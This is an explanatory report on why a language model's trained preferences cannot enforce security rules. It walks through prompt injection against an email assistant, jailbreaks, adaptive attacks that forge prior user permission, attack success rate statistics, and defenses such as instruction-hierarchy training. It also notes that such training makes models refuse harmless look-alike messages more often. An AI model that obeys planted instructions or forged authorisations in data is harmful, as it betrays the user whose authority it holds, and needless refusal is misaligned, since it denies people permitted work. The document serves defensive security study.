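# Why a language model's learned preferences cannot guarantee security

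## What a language model does with text, and what security asks of it

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes how likely each possible next fragment is. Chatbots, coding tools and email assistants run on such models. The companies that make these models train them to refuse some requests, such as help with building a weapon, and to prioritize some people's instructions over others'. Many products rely on that training to enforce rules, such as keeping a file private or sending no money without approval. Whether training can reliably enforce such rules is a question in computer security. The answer depends on what the model computes and on what a security engineer means by saying that a rule holds.

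Suppose a firm builds an email assistant on top of a language model. The assistant reads the user's inbox, answers questions about it and can send mail. The firm instructs it never to forward messages to strangers, meaning anyone outside the user's contact list.

### Tokens and prediction

Before the model runs, ordinary software cuts the text into tokens, which are short words, pieces of longer words and punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, so the model receives a list of integers. Willison (2023) pointed out in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection* that even if an application's author puts quotation marks or other delimiters around untrusted text, the delimiters and the text go into the same list.

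From the list so far, x₁ … xₜ, the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(next token is v, given x₁ … xₜ) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ_w exp(z_w / T)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary. T is the "temperature", which the model's operator sets. The lower the temperature, the more the probability is concentrated on the highest-scoring tokens. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the list and runs the model on the longer list. It repeats this until it draws a token that means "stop". Drawing tokens this way is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and something else on the next.

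The exponential of a number is never zero, so the formula gives every token a nonzero probability. Operators often discard the least likely tokens, for instance by keeping only the forty most likely at each step. But which tokens they discard depends on the text so far, and an attacker may have written some of that text.

### From text predictor to assistant

A developer first trains the model to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model does little except continue text. Given a question, it may continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training data. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the two steps that usually turn a base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer keeps the next-token objective but trains on examples of instructions paired with good responses.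 This adjusts all of the model's parameters and makes it more likely to follow instructions, but it does not teach the model which of two acceptable responses is better. Developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback for that. People compare responses, a second model (the reward model) is trained to predict their judgements, and further training pushes the language model toward responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on these methods, follows the same order and also covers newer variants, some of which don't use a separate reward model.

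Training produces refusals in the same way. The training examples include harmful requests followed by polite refusals, refusing earns a higher reward, and the parameters shift until the opening words of a refusal become very likely after a request of that kind. Nobody writes code that checks for weapons and halts. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes AI assistants as "grown" in training, unlike normal software. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three Anthropic researchers, proposes that a model learns to simulate many characters during its first training, and that later training elicits and refines one of them, the Assistant. This is a theory, though the paper presents several kinds of evidence for it. If it is right, declining to help with a weapon is typical behaviour for the Assistant character.

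In this report, a learned preference is a tendency, acquired in training, to produce one kind of output over another. One example is the tendency to refuse some requests. Another is the tendency to follow the firm's instructions over instructions in an email the model reads, which works only if the model can tell the two apart.

### The whole prompt as one string

Applications mark the difference with role tags. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how a model receives system instructions, user queries, retrieved content and its own earlier reasoning as one continuous stream, which the tags divide into parts. The tags are themselves tokens in the stream. In the format that OpenAI (2025) published for its gpt-oss models, token 200006 opens a message, the name of the role follows it, and token 200007 closes the message.

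Here is the email assistant's prompt on an ordinary morning. Words in parentheses stand in for the markers, and this version leaves out the step where the model asks to open the inbox.

> (system message begins) You help the user with email. You can search the inbox and send mail. Never forward messages to strangers. (message ends) (user message begins) What came in this morning? (message ends) (tool message begins) From: Harbour Dental. Your appointment has moved to Thursday at nine. From: Lee Marsh. Here is the signed lease. (message ends) (assistant message begins)

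The string ends there because the model is meant to continue it. The continuation may be a summary for the user or a tool call, which is text that names the send function, an address and a message body. Ordinary software then reads the tool call and carries it out. The model has no other way to send anything, so the assistant forwards the lease to a stranger exactly when the model produces a tool call with a stranger's address and the software executes it.

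The labels can be quite trustworthy. OpenAI (2024), in an early specification of how its models should behave, noted that the application always sets the role and the model never generates it. In a well-built application, the dentist's email arrives under the tool label, and its sender cannot change that. But the label's effect on the output depends on training. OpenAI's format ranks five roles, with system at the top, then developer (where the firm's own instructions would go), user, assistant and tool. Developers train the model to follow this ranking when instructions conflict, so following it is a learned preference too, and no step in the sampling procedure checks the ranking. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that current models "simply do not enforce a security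 boundary between instructions and data".

### Preference and enforcement

A harmless case in OpenAI's guide makes the contrast clear. Suppose a shopping application needs every answer as a list in a fixed machine-readable layout. The application's author can describe the layout in the prompt, and the model will usually comply. The guide warns that the description only influences the model and does not guarantee the layout. For a guarantee, the author has to write the layout down as a formal grammar and apply it during sampling. At each step a small program works out which tokens the grammar allows next, sets the probability of all the others to zero, and only then lets the draw go ahead. From then on no prompt can produce a token that breaks the grammar, whatever scores the model computes. (A length limit can still cut the list short, and a well-formed list can still contain the wrong groceries.)

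Enforcement is a mechanism that makes a stated rule hold for every input an attacker can send, not only typical ones. For the email assistant, it could be a few lines of code in the mail software that compare each recipient with the contact list and drop the message if there is no match.

Enforcement can be secure even with a very small probability of failure. Anyone who guesses at a 128-bit cryptographic key has some chance of hitting it, but engineers can calculate that chance in advance, and clever wording does not increase it. Developers have no such figure for a learned preference. They know only how the model behaved on the inputs that somebody tried.

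This is the difference between average-case reliability and worst-case security. Let f(x) be the probability that the assistant breaks the forwarding rule after reading email x. Average-case reliability depends on the mean of f(x) over the emails that ordinarily arrive, while worst-case security depends on the largest value of f(x) over all the emails an attacker could write. These two values can differ greatly. If f(x) is close to 1 for one possible email in a billion and zero for the rest, the firm could run the assistant for years without an incident, until someone finds such an email and sends it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, treats the two as separate attributes of an AI system, accuracy and robustness, and notes that optimising for one often reduces the other.

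Security engineers adopted the worst case as their standard long before language models existed. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder called the prevention of all unauthorised use "a negative kind of requirement", which is hard to prove because the designer must show that the system stops every possible threat. They observed that ordinary use is poor evidence of this, since ordinary users seldom try improper ways of gaining access. They also did not count features that prevent mistakes as security, even when those features work so well that any breach is probably deliberate. By that standard, a model's trained reluctance to forward mail to strangers is not a security feature if it only stops accidents.

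In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham discussed the short exchanges of messages that computers use to identify one another, where a hostile opponent can alter any message at will. They wrote that the engineer's task is in effect to program a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in the foreword to *Security Engineering*, contrasted this with "Murphy's computer", which suffers only random errors. Software that can handle random errors may have no defence against an opponent who chooses the errors.

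### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

An adversarial input is text, or any other input, that someone chooses in order to make a model break a rule it normally follows. The two main kinds differ in who attacks, who is harmed and whose rule the model breaks.

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. For example, the user asks the email assistant to write malicious software and disguises the request with a story or a cipher until the model complies. The developer set the rule against this and trained the model to refuse. The user gets what they wanted, and the harm falls on other people.

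In a prompt injection, the attacker may never interact with the assistant directly. They send an email containing text that directs the assistant to forward the lease to an outside address. When the user asks what came in this morning, the software pastes the email into the string under the tool label, and the model continues from there. If the attack works, the assistant forwards the lease despite the firm's rule, and the user is harmed without having done anything wrong. NIST lists almost exactly this case, a model in an email client that forwards messages to an attacker's inbox, and explains that such models combine the channel for data with the channel for instructions. The victim can also be the operator. In David C's example, a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV for a recruiter's screening model to approve it.

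People use the term "prompt injection" loosely, and Willison (2024) complained that they keep saying it when they mean jailbreaking. NIST calls it "direct" prompt injection when a user's own message overrides the application's instructions, and "indirect" when a third party plants the text. The term is best kept for planted text, because the defences differ. A firm can close a jailbreaker's account, but the sender of a hostile email has none. Asking the user for confirmation before the software sends anything can help against an injection, because the user is the victim and wants to prevent the attack, but it doesn't help when the user is the jailbreaker.

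### Attack success rate

Researchers measure both kinds of attack by the attack success rate: the share of attempts, or of test scenarios within a stated number of attempts, in which the attacker gets the forbidden result. The two halves of that definition describe different quantities. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates usually count the goals an attacker reached, not the attacks that worked, and that studies differ in how many tries they allow per goal. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

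1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p at 1%, that comes to about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 392. The figure of 392 comes from a real comparison. An earlier study reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, and concluded that its method was more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the study's own method had 392 sampled responses per request in which to succeed, while the rival had one.

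Asking repeatedly can greatly raise the chance of a harmful response, even without an attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave 50 harmful requests, in their original wording, to Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023. With one response per request, none succeeded. When they sampled 100 responses per request at an ordinary temperature, half of the requests drew at least one response that a judging model counted as harmful. Llama 2 is far behind current models, so the 50% figure is weak evidence about them. The increase from zero is more informative, because the model and the requests were the same in both tests.

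The measured success rate also depends on how replies are judged. In the same study, requests translated into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time when any reply without a stock refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time when the judging model read the replies. For one of the three models tested, 31 of the 50 selected replies only translated the request back into English.

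The formula uses the same p for every goal, although p varies between goals. Suppose two models each fail on 1% of single tries, but in the first every goal has a 1% chance of success, while in the second one goal in a hundred always succeeds and the rest never do. After 392 tries per goal, attacks will have succeeded on about 98% of goals against the first model and still only 1% against the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder form of this when they raised the temperature on Llama 2 models. The average single-try success rate stayed near 20% over most of the temperature range, but the success rate over 49 tries rose because more requests had gone from almost no chance of success to a small one. The formula also doesn't cover an adaptive attacker, who learns from each failure and changes the next attempt.

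Each attempt against the email assistant is an email, which costs next to nothing to send. A success rate of 1% could mean that one hostile message in a hundred gets the lease forwarded, or that one attacker in a hundred succeeds when each sends a thousand messages. A firm would need to know which before deciding whether to let the assistant send mail.

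## The argument, premise by premise

The argument against relying on training to uphold a rule has four premises:

1. A language model is a single function from a string of tokens to a probability distribution over outputs.
2. Nothing in that function makes one instruction outrank another for every possible string. Any ranking comes from training on a finite number of examples.
3. An attacker writes part of the string and can try many versions.
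4. What counts for security is the worst input within the attacker's reach.

The conclusion is that the trained ranking cannot serve as enforcement.

To see how the premises fit together, let f(x) again be the probability that the email assistant forwards mail to a stranger after reading email x, and let X be the set of all emails an attacker could send. Enforcement requires that

f(x) ≤ ε for every x in X

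where ε is negligible and the firm knows it in advance. Training and testing give the developer information about f only at the emails somebody tried. To say anything about the rest of X, the developer needs some further fact about f, such as a limit on how much it can change between one email and another. Nobody has a fact of that kind that covers every email an attacker could write. Testing them all is out of the question too: with a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10²⁶⁵⁰ different strings of 500 tokens.

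The argument fails where the attacker's reach is small. If an outsider can supply only one of 200 country codes, and the rest of the prompt never changes, the firm can run the model on all 200 and read off the probabilities. An attacker has far more reach with an email assistant. Willison, writing about delimiters in 2023, said the attacker has "an effectively unlimited set of options". An application can strip delimiters out of incoming text or use random ones that nobody can guess, but Willison got past delimiters with text that contained none and made the original task look finished.

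Researchers call the ranking in premise 2 the instruction hierarchy. Models in 2024 often gave a developer's system prompt the same priority as text from untrusted users and third parties, so OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) proposed training models to follow such a ranking. They had to be trained to follow it because it was not part of the function.

Because the ranking comes from examples, it can hold for one kind of input and fail for another. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) compared Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, with SecAlign, a version further trained to resist prompt injection. On 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest, neither model sent the email the attacker wanted. The researchers then gave both models ordinary-looking business emails that asked for a reply, though the user had asked only for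 a summary. Neither model should have replied, but Llama replied to about half of the emails. SecAlign replied to 85% of those that simply asked and 88% of those that falsely claimed authorisation. The researchers don't know why the extra training made things worse. One possibility they give is that it suppressed only responses to the typical wording of injections. Both models are well behind current ones, so the percentages matter less than the contrast between the two tests.

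### Three conclusions of different strength

The "cannot" in the conclusion could mean that no guarantee exists, that attackers can in practice find inputs that make the model break its rules, or that no training could ever remove such inputs. These claims are easy to confuse, but each needs different support.

The lack of a guarantee follows almost directly from the premises. If the ranking comes from finite examples and the attacker can write strings unlike any of them, good behaviour on the examples does not establish good behaviour on the worst string. This holds even if the model never breaks the rule. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) defend a claim of this strength, arguing that training alone cannot provide a deterministic guarantee. They say explicitly that they do not expect that attackers will compromise every deployment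 or that trained defences will be useless.

Attackers can try many versions of an input, so they can probably find one that breaks the model, but only experiments can show whether they do in practice and how many tries it takes. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested an email assistant built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, again with a user who had not authorised sending anything. With a fixed set of emails, the assistant sent a message in 0.67% of cases, or one in 150. The researchers then had a second copy of the same model write the emails, with feedback after every failure and up to 15 rounds in each of three separate runs. This succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message in which the user gave permission. The best of these emails also worked, unchanged, in 63.3% of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6% on Gemini 3 Pro.

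However, the assistant's instructions let it send mail when the user had authorised it, so the attacker had to forge a permission rather than overcome a flat ban. Attacks also very rarely succeed against the best models of late 2026 on some tests, which suggests that an attacker would have to search longer for one that works.

The four premises do not imply that no training could ever remove such inputs. A finite set of examples could in principle produce a ranking that holds everywhere. A trivial case is a model that answers every message with the same refusal, which never forwards anything but is useless. An argument for impossibility therefore has to require that the model stay useful and explain why any useful model must have the weakness.

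Opinions differ on whether such a reason exists. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security firms, conjectures that persistent attackers will always evade model-based methods of separating instructions from data. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", according to Fortune (2025). In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) call the problem unsolvable at one point, but they also write that nobody knows whether a model could be immune while trusted commands and untrusted inputs share a channel. Researchers have proved some versions of the impossibility claim, each under its own assumptions.

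The lack of a guarantee is enough to support the conclusion about enforcement. A firm that uses a mechanism to enforce a rule must have reason to think the mechanism will work on every input, and a good record on past inputs does not provide that reason. How urgently the firm should act depends on how easily attackers can find inputs that make the mechanism fail.

### How databases keep commands and data apart

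Premise 1 alone does not establish the conclusion. A database also takes in a string and produces an output, yet nobody concludes from this that databases are impossible to secure. The difference between databases and language models is clearest in SQL injection, an attack that engineers learned to prevent.

SQL is a language in which applications send commands to databases. A web application often builds a command by joining its own text to something a visitor typed. Su and Wassermann (2006), in *The Essence of Command Injection Attacks in Web Applications*, give the example of an online shop that looks up a customer's stored card numbers:

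> SELECT cardnum FROM accounts WHERE uname='John' AND cardtype=2

The visitor supplied "John" and "2". An attacker can replace the 2 with a longer text that adds an alternative condition which is always true, and the database then returns every card number it holds. In the example, the shop's programmer had neutralised any quotation marks in the input, but this didn't prevent the attack because the card type is a number and has no quotation marks around it to break out of.

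Before a database runs a command, it parses the command into a tree that shows its grammatical structure. In the honest command, "2" sits under a single node that represents a number. The attacker's text does not fit under any single node, because part of it is a number and part is a new condition in the command. Su and Wassermann define an attack as a grammatical command in which some piece of the user's input is not one complete unit of a permitted kind. Their defence marks where each piece of input begins and ends, then parses the command with a modified grammar that allows only a permitted unit between each pair of markers. If the parse fails, the command never reaches the database. They proved that, for all inputs, this method lets a command through if and only if the command is grammatical and is not an attack.

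They also tried it on five web applications, each written in two programming languages. In each language it blocked all 18,424 attacks and allowed all 3,824 legitimate requests. The proof already implied this result, so the trial mainly checked that they had written the software correctly. There is no such proof for a language model's learned preferences, and trials like this are the main evidence.

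The software was vulnerable because it used random four-letter strings as markers, which an attacker could eventually guess by trying every combination. Su and Wassermann described a fix in which the software searches the input for the markers and flags any it finds, so that the parser reads them as plain text. Willison considered nearly the same fix for delimiters in prompts. The fix works for a database because the parser handles markers by a fixed rule. In a language model, it blocks only the delimiter strings, and an attacker can still use any other text.

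The standard remedy, a parameterised query, is simpler. The application sends the command with a blank where the input belongs, and sends the input separately. The database parses the command first and puts the input into the blank as a plain value only after the parse tree is fixed. If someone types a condition where the card type should go, the database treats the whole text as a card type. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) stresses that this holds regardless of the input.

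A parser and a language model both map strings to outputs, but the parser's rule holds by construction, and an engineer can check it for all strings at once by reasoning about the grammar. Language models have no such grammar. In *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, Willison (2022) quoted the programmer Glyph, who observed that fixes for SQL injection work by correcting syntax errors, and that AI has no formal syntax to correct. Willison added that if a protection against SQL injection worked in 99% of cases, somebody would eventually find the exception. He hoped model providers would offer separate inputs for instructions and user text, and he wanted formal research to show that the separation held.

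The database guarantee does not cover a command the programmer wrote incorrectly, and it does not protect firms that fail to use it. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the victims of SQL injection in the 2010s.

### Whistling into the telephone

Telephone engineers had faced the same problem earlier. Schneier (2024) recounts in *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* that AT&T's network in the 1960s sent its control signals as tones along the same path as callers' voices. Anyone who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could call for free, and a plastic whistle that came in cereal boxes produced that tone. AT&T could stop particular tricks by changing the tones, complicating them or trying to keep them secret, but callers could still put sound onto the path that carried the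 commands. The lasting fix was Signaling System 7, a 1980s standard that moved the commands to a separate channel, so the equipment no longer acted on sounds from callers.

Schneier expects the defences of language models to stay piecemeal, like AT&T's changes of tone, because he thinks a model's data cannot be separated from its commands. He argues that models "self-modify based on their input data", and that people want them to. An ordinary model's parameters do not change when it reads an email, so this is not literally true, but its next output depends on everything in its input, which is enough for his point. A telephone switch can route a call without being affected by the conversation, but an email assistant cannot summarise emails unless they affect its output.

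### What a label can and cannot do

Ordinary software attaches role labels, and the sender of an email cannot change them, so they may seem to supply the missing separation. They can fail in one way that software can fix completely. In 2024 Willison passed on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy about tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens. If a tokenizer converts markers in an email into special tokens, the sender can type a marker and open a fake user message, which Karpathy called equivalent to SQL injection. To prevent this, the tokenizer must encode any marker in the email as ordinary characters.

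Bhattarai and Vu set out three requirements for real separation of commands and data. The system must classify each piece of text by an authenticated channel, not by its content. It must be able to check the classification before it acts. Text classed as data must never trigger an operation reserved for commands. Properly applied role labels meet the first two requirements, because they are authentic and software can check them. But the model's response to a label is learned, so an email that carries the tool label can still trigger the send function, which violates the third.

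Bhattarai and Vu also say that the model's input contains no unforgeable record of provenance, meaning where a piece of text came from and so how far to trust it. That is too strong for a well-built application, where the input contains real marker tokens that the email's sender cannot produce. However, the sender can still write text that the model treats as coming from someone else. Ye and colleagues found that the models they studied judge who is speaking more by the style of the text than by its label.

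*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds the label into the model's architecture. A model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. ASIDE groups these numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees if the token belongs to data. The word "send" in an email therefore enters the model as a different vector from "send" in an instruction, and nothing the sender writes can undo that. The researchers fine-tuned several small open models with this rotation, without any training on attacks, and compared them with versions that marked data by special tokens and a written explanation. The average success rate of injections fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. Training on attacks might lower the rates further. But the rotation guarantees only that the mark reaches the model, and the model's response to a rotated token still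 depends on parameters set by training.

pnote.eu's *Prompt injection is not about segmentation*, by a newsletter writer named Przemek, argues that telling instructions from data is the easier part of the problem. He asked a model to check the grammar of a message that included a request for a pirate joke instead, and the model told the joke. When he gave a model the same input and asked it to separate the instruction from the data, it did so correctly. His explanation is that the data is supposed to influence the output, since nobody can correct a message without reading it. The hard part is steering the model so that the message has only the intended influence. This is one informal example, but the distinction explains why even perfect labels would not be enough to prevent prompt injection.

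*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds two complications. An agent, a model that acts through tools, often should follow instructions it finds in data, such as a web page's directions for using a service. False data can also do damage even if the agent follows no instruction in it. Suppose an email from a stranger gives a wrong address for Lee Marsh, and the user later asks the assistant to send Lee the lease. The assistant could send it to the wrong person while following only the user's instruction.

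### The confusable deputy

David C thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous because it leads people to expect a fix as complete as the parameterised query. He would rather treat a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

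Tymshare's customers used a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run. The compiler kept usage statistics in its own directory, so it had permission to write files there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one named the billing file. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

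Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one to use for a given operation. Tymshare tried a system call that let a program choose between two authorities, but some programs needed more than two. The rules for opening a file grew until they contained fourteen ANDs and ORs. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a single object that both identifies a file and gives permission to write to it. The compiler holds a capability for the statistics file and uses it only when it writes statistics. For debugging output it uses a capability supplied by the customer, so a customer who has no capability for the billing file cannot direct debugging output there.

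The email assistant is a deputy in the same position, since it holds the user's authority to send mail and reads text from strangers. David C argues that engineers can cure a classical confused deputy but not a language model, because a model only predicts the next token and has no inherent distinction between data and instructions. Hardy's compiler helps to explain why the cure does not carry over directly. One passage of its source code writes statistics and another writes debugging output, so a programmer can attach a different capability to each. A language model produces a request to send mail by the same computation whether the user's question or a stranger's email prompted it, so a programmer has no separate passage to attach the user's authority to.

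This reasoning shows that the model offers no guarantee. David C is more careful about whether the problem is permanent, calling it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection the way they can SQL injection. "Inherently confusable" also describes the model, not the whole product. The harm a confused deputy can do depends on how much authority the surrounding software gives it, and his advice to designers focuses on that authority.

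### Human deputies

Firms already trust employees to apply rules, even though strangers can trick them. Schneier and Raghavan point out that a drive-through worker would not hand over the money in the cash drawer to a customer who ordered a cheeseburger and added "ignore previous instructions". They credit this to instinct, norms learned from repeated dealings, workplace procedures, and a habit of stopping when something feels wrong. A worker who is unsure can also ask the boss. But they admit that these defences sometimes fail. In the 1990s and 2000s, a caller posing as a police officer talked restaurant managers into strip-searching their employees.

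OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an AI agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer gives the worker rules, expects some customers to deceive the worker anyway, and uses software to cap the refunds. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist such manipulation better than a person would, but still recommends giving AI agents the kinds of limits a human worker would have. The comparison supports the argument because employers don't count on a worker's good judgement to enforce limits either.

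The news site The Decoder objected to an earlier version of this comparison, arguing that scams exploit inattention, trust and time pressure, whereas prompt injection exploits a technical flaw in the architecture of language models. For the worst case, though, where a weakness comes from matters less than whether anyone can put a limit on it, and nobody can do that for a person either. A more practical difference is how attackers find an approach that works. A clerk who has just turned away a forged permission slip will look harder at the next one, but an assistant that starts each conversation afresh has no memory of earlier attempts unless the software supplies it. An attacker can also rehearse in private on the same model.

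### Firm values and missing facts

A model with firm enough values might be as hard to persuade as people who cannot be talked into certain things, and nothing in the four premises rules this out. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found some support for the idea. In one version of their experiment, they told the attacking model to use only persuasion, such as a warning that delay would harm the user, and not to invent permissions. This rarely worked against Claude Sonnet 4.6, although forged permissions nearly always did. The attack succeeded against GPT-5.2 in 79.0% of cases, but the researchers treat that figure with caution because the attacking model did not reliably keep to persuasion.

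Firm values do not help a model find out whether a permission is genuine. Bhattarai and Vu observe that authorisation depends on the circumstances and not on the text, so even a perfectly aligned model has no ground truth to consult. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make the argument for any possible agent. Suppose someone emails an agent to request a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it, and the agent cannot check. An honest claimant and an attacker could send identical emails, so the agent must pay both with the same probability p. It pays the attacker with probability p and refuses the honest claimant with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates add up to 1 however the developer trained the agent. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes the related claim that if the input does not contain the user's intent and the limits of the agent's authority, training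 can teach only "a surface correlate" of safe action.

This is a reason why no training could remove the weakness, but it applies only to rules that depend on facts missing from the input. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian accept that whether such pairs of cases arise depends on what the agent can verify, and a call to the head of department would settle this one. The argument applies equally to a human clerk or a program that has learned nothing. It doesn't apply to the rule against forwarding mail to strangers if the software puts the contact list in the prompt. The model then has all the information it needs, and a model with firm enough values could follow the rule on every email anyone might write. But the firm would have no way to establish that its own model would always do so, though it can establish this for a few lines of code that compare the address with the list.

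## How training teaches a model whose instructions to follow

Developers teach a model to rank instructions in much the same way as they teach it to refuse requests. They build conversations in which two instructions conflict, score the model's replies, and adjust the parameters to make replies that follow the higher-ranked instruction more likely. A model trained this way usually handles conflicts better, including some kinds that were not in its training. How far the improvement extends depends partly on where the conflicts come from and how the scoring works.

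### Examples of agreement and conflict

OpenAI developed an early version of this training in 2024 with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model should follow all its instructions when they agree, so the researchers split requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into pieces, put the pieces into messages of different rank, and trained the model to reply as it would to the whole request. When a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher-ranked one, the model should usually ignore the lower one. The researchers therefore trained it to give the answer it would have given without seeing that instruction, or to refuse if it could not sensibly proceed.

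For web browsing, they took existing examples of a model answering questions from search results, used a second model to plant instructions in the results, and kept the original answers as targets. The same method would work for the email assistant. The input would be an inbox with a planted order to forward the lease, and the target would be a summary of the same inbox without the planted order in it.

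This improved resistance to attacks by up to 63%, compared with a version trained without the hierarchy examples. Resistance also rose by up to 34% against types of attack that the researchers had deliberately left out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser. Training worked far better than describing the ranking in the system message. But the trained model was more likely to refuse harmless messages that resembled attacks, and the researchers thought it was probably still vulnerable to "powerful adversarial attacks".

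### What the preference loss rewards

OpenAI's examples showed the model good replies. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) argued in *SecAlign* that training also needs examples of replies to avoid. There are so many possible replies that raising the probability of a good one has little effect on the probability of any particular bad one.

One method trains the model on pairs of replies. It takes an ordinary training example, such as a request for a Python function that tests whether a number is prime. It then adds a question from another example, such as whether dinosaurs exist, to the end of the first example's data. The training favors the reply that gives the function over the one that answers the question about dinosaurs. Both replies are already in the dataset, so no person has to judge which is better.

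For an input x, let the margin m(x) be the log-odds by which the model favours the good reply over the bad one, which is the logarithm of P(good reply | x) / P(bad reply | x). Let m₀(x) be the same margin before this training began. The loss for one pair, known as direct preference optimisation, is

loss = −log σ( β · [m(x) − m₀(x)] )

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and β is a constant the developer picks. Chen and colleagues used 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over all the pairs. With β at 0.1, the loss on a pair is 0.69 when the margin has not changed, 0.31 when it has risen by 10, and 0.007 when it has risen by 50. Raising the margin therefore lowers the loss, but each further increase lowers it by less.

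The formula has no term for inputs outside the training set, so any change in the margin on a new email is a side effect of changes made for other inputs. The side effect is often good, because similar inputs pass through the same parameters in similar ways, but nothing in the formula requires it. The formula also covers only one bad reply per input, and it rewards a rise in the margin regardless of the final level. If the old model favoured the bad reply with a margin of −100, a rise to −50 brings the loss close to zero, even though the new model still strongly favours the bad reply.

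SecAlign's results were still good for their time. Automatically optimised attacks that had full access to the model succeeded in up to 97% of cases against an unprotected Llama 3 8B. An earlier defence that trained only on good replies reduced this to 45%, and SecAlign reduced it to 8%. SecAlign's training data contained only simple planted instructions, so its resistance generalised to optimised ones. But the model was small, the attacker only had to make it print a fixed word, and *May I have your Attention?* (2025) reported stronger attacks that broke defences of this type.

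Chen and colleagues later used an improved version of the method on a 70-billion-parameter model. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's experiment, a hardened Llama of that size replied to strangers' business emails more often than the original did. This may be partly because the planted question in the pairs described above has nothing to do with the task, whereas the business emails asked for something that fitted it.

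A newer method, *SecPO* (2026), also trains on simple instruction-following examples. In tests with fixed attacks on two sets of agent tasks, no attack succeeded against it, while 2.2% and 4.8% succeeded against Meta-SecAlign, the improved version of SecAlign. The paper also describes a case where the planted text fitted the task, by asking a medical assistant for a plausible but wrong diagnosis. The older model gave the wrong diagnosis, while the newer one answered correctly.

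The basic loss treats every broken rule as equally serious. Bolliger and Jäger (2026), in *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, changed it so that worse violations have a larger target rise in the margin. They ranked five sources of text, from the platform's rules down to tool output. With their settings, the target rise is 48 for a pair where an instruction in tool output conflicts with the platform's rules, and 3 where it conflicts with the user's instructions. Llama 3.1 8B followed the ranking more often when trained with this loss than with the basic one, and made half as many needless refusals. But the targets apply only to the pairs in the training set.

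### IH-Challenge

OpenAI returned to the problem in March 2026 with a training set called IH-Challenge. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) first defines the ranking exactly. The definition starts with all possible replies and goes through the roles in order: system, developer, user, tool. At each role, only the replies that also satisfy that role's instructions are kept, unless none would be left, in which case that role's instructions are ignored. So if the system message requires English, a user's request for French has no effect, but a request for fewer than 50 words does.

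A model learns from examples to approximate the result of this procedure, rather than carrying it out when it writes a reply. Guo and colleagues followed three rules when they built those examples.

Apart from the conflict, the tasks had to be easy, such as including the word "kiwi" or keeping a PIN secret. Failure on a hard task may only mean that the model could not do it.

A short Python script had to be able to grade every reply, whatever the lower-ranked message contained. Many developers instead use another language model as the judge, but such judges make mistakes that a model in training can learn to exploit.

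Finally, no shortcut could earn a high score on all the tasks. A model might learn to refuse whenever it sees a password, so the tasks include harmless requests that look like forbidden ones, where refusing counts as a failure. When the researchers left these out, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score for avoiding needless refusals fell from 0.950 to 0.831 and helpfulness fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

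Each step of training then runs as follows:

1. A task supplies a high-ranked instruction, a blank where the lower-ranked message goes, and a grading script.
2. An attacking model, with its own safety training removed, writes a message for the blank and tries it on the current version of the model in training. It sees whether the reply passed, revises the message, and repeats this up to a fixed number of times.
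3. The final message goes into the blank, and the model in training produces several replies.
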